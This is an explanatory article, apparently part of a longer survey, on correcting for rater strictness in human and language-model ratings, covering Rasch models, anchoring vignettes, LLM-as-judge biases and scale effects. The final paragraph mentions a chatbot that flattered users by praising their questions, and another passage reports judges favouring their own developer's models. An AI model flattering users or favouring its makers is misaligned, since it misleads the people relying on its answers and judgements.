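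| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | |
| Rater 2 | | 2 | 4 |

Rater 1 gave A a 4 and rater 2 gave C a 4, so the raw scores are equal. But rater 2 scored B one point lower than rater 1 did, so rater 1 would presumably have given C a 5, which would put C ahead of A. This conclusion depends entirely on the two ratings of B. If rater 2 gave B a 2 by mistake, the correction adds an error to all of rater 2's other scores. Researchers should therefore have raters score several of the same items, covering the full range of quality.

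We can also link raters through other raters. If rater 2 shares items with rater 1 and with rater 3, we can compare raters 1 and 3 even if they have no items in common. Errors build up along such a chain, so with four independent links of equal precision, the standard error is twice that of a single link.

Software may print a strictness value for every rater even when the groups aren't connected, for example by assuming that each group has the same average strictness. That assumption is reasonable if the researcher assigned raters to groups at random, but not if one group consists of doctors and the other of patients.

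The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which *Rating the Raters* uses, shows how to link raters across a large dataset. It contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people, each of whom could rate only a small part of it. Each of 70 reference comments received more than 200 sets of ratings, and together these comments formed the basis for the rating scale.

### Anchoring vignettes

Surveys often ask people to rate their own health or happiness, so no shared item links their ratings. In 2004 Gary King and his colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates in addition to their own situation. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for choosing vignettes and analysing the answers.

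Researchers could use the same idea for AI outputs by having everyone rate the same few test cases, or vignettes. Unlike a reference item, a vignette has no stated value. For example, two people might each rate a chatbot answer and two vignettes for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

| | Mild test case | Serious test case | Chatbot answer | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
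| Rater 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between the two cases |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Worse than both |

Both raters gave the answer a 3, but rater 2 thought it was much more harmful relative to the test cases than rater 1 did. This comparison uses only the order of each person's scores, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal.

The method relies on two assumptions, and *Slipping anchor?* proposes ways to test them. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for whatever they are really rating. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of the quality in a given vignette. In health surveys, the evidence for response consistency has been encouraging, but people in different countries and social groups have seemed to see different levels of health in the same vignette.

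Response consistency should be easier to achieve with AI outputs, because the test cases can be the same kind of thing as the real items. Raters shouldn't know which items are test cases, since students who learned to call some sounds "anchors" scored them differently. Vignette equivalence is a bigger problem for ratings of harm. If rater 2 gave the serious case a 2 because they thought it was fairly harmless, the low score reflects a moral view rather than a habit, and the correction would treat that view as an error. This is less of a problem for speech quality, because a researcher can add a known amount of noise to a recording, though listeners may still differ in how much it bothers them.

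### Language models as raters

Researchers now use the same statistical models to study language models that act as raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to the scores that people and language models gave to summaries. In these Rasch models, a higher rater value means a stricter rater, one who gives lower scores. Each Rasch model has its own zero point, so a person and a language model with the same value may not be equally strict unless something links the scales.

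*Rating the Raters* compares language models directly with human raters by fixing the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at values estimated from human ratings. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. All nine had lower strictness values than the median human.

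On this scale, a lower value means that a rater calls comments hateful more readily. Higher categories stand for more hatefulness, so a "strict" rater is one who seldom uses them. The models' low values therefore mean that they judged the comments more harshly than the typical person did. On a scale of quality, the same low value would have meant a generous rater. Among 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher values (a correlation of 0.52), so they called comments hateful less readily.

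A single strictness value doesn't describe these models well. Of 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall strictness predicted. The models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Subtracting one constant from all their answers would therefore move the answers to some questions closer to human ratings and others further away.

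The ratings also showed that the thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When a higher threshold lies below a lower one, a category between them is never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness, so it adds little to the scale. Agreement figures had hidden this fault, since the models agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. Asking the questions in reverse order lowered by 46 percent the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the next higher category.

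Katoch and colleagues combined a Rasch model with a model of pairwise choices to correct for several biases of language-model judges at once. On MT-Bench, they estimated that the judge favoured longer answers, answers in second position and models from its own developer. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, meaning that about one pair of models in ten was ordered differently.

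The correction for favouritism should be treated with caution. Katoch and colleagues report that models from the judge's own developer gained most from it, although removing favouritism should have lowered their scores. Those models may also be better, and it is impossible to tell from the judge's scores alone whether they reflect quality or favouritism. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that corrected scores measure the intended quality.

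*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small number of human ratings as the standard for adjusting the scores of six language-model judges. Its ordinal model assumes that human and language-model ratings reflect the same underlying preference, but that features such as length also influence the language models' ratings. The adjusted scores predicted human ratings better on two benchmarks. However, the method also adjusts scores towards any bias in the human ratings, so it can make a judge's scores more like people's without making them more accurate.

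Corrections may also stop working when the scale changes. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score the same texts on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its number of points, moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average and moved roughly 20 percent of texts into a different third of the scale. Some of this comes from rounding, because a model that would give 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 has to choose the middle or the top of a three-point scale.

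The effect was largest for toxicity, where 29 to 40 percent of texts changed category. On scales such as −5 to 5, the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", although 0 was the midpoint and meant moderate toxicity. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference. In a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues cite, people also used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 10.

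Language models also overuse certain numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that Llama-3.3-70B gave most political advertisements either 1 or 8 when it scored their negativity from 1 to 9. They got better results by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model assigns 60 percent to 8 and 40 percent to 6, the text gets 7.2 instead of 8.

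Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers to test questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. This advantage may not hold for ratings of quality, since a study of graded judgements found only small differences between scales of different lengths.

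### Disagreements that remain after correction

All these corrections work best when raters would put the items in the same order apart from random error. If one rater scores three answers 5, 3 and 1, and another scores them 1, 3 and 5, both raters have the same mean and spread, so subtracting each rater's mean doesn't reduce their disagreement. A Rasch model estimates that the three answers are equally good. Its fit statistics may show that there is a problem, but they can't show which rater to believe. In *Too Late to Prune*, correlations between raters were no higher than 0.55, so much of their disagreement would remain after correcting for differences in strictness.

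A correction can also hide a misunderstanding. Some people who rated AI-generated images for harm judged the prompt as well as the image. If a few raters judged only the prompts, and the prompts sounded harmless, they would give low scores. A Rasch model would adjust their scores as if they were reluctant to report harm, but the corrected scores would still describe the prompts. The researcher has to find the misunderstanding by asking raters to explain their scores, then reword the question and collect new ratings.

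No model can detect from new ratings alone that everyone's standards have changed. If every rater becomes stricter by 1 on the Rasch scale, the scores are the same as if every output had become worse by 1. Having people rate old outputs again can reveal such a shift, as it can for speech systems, provided that people still value the same things. If raters in 2023 liked a chatbot that praised their questions and raters now find this irritating, the ranking of the old outputs will change as well as their scores, and no single adjustment can put the two sets of ratings on the same scale.
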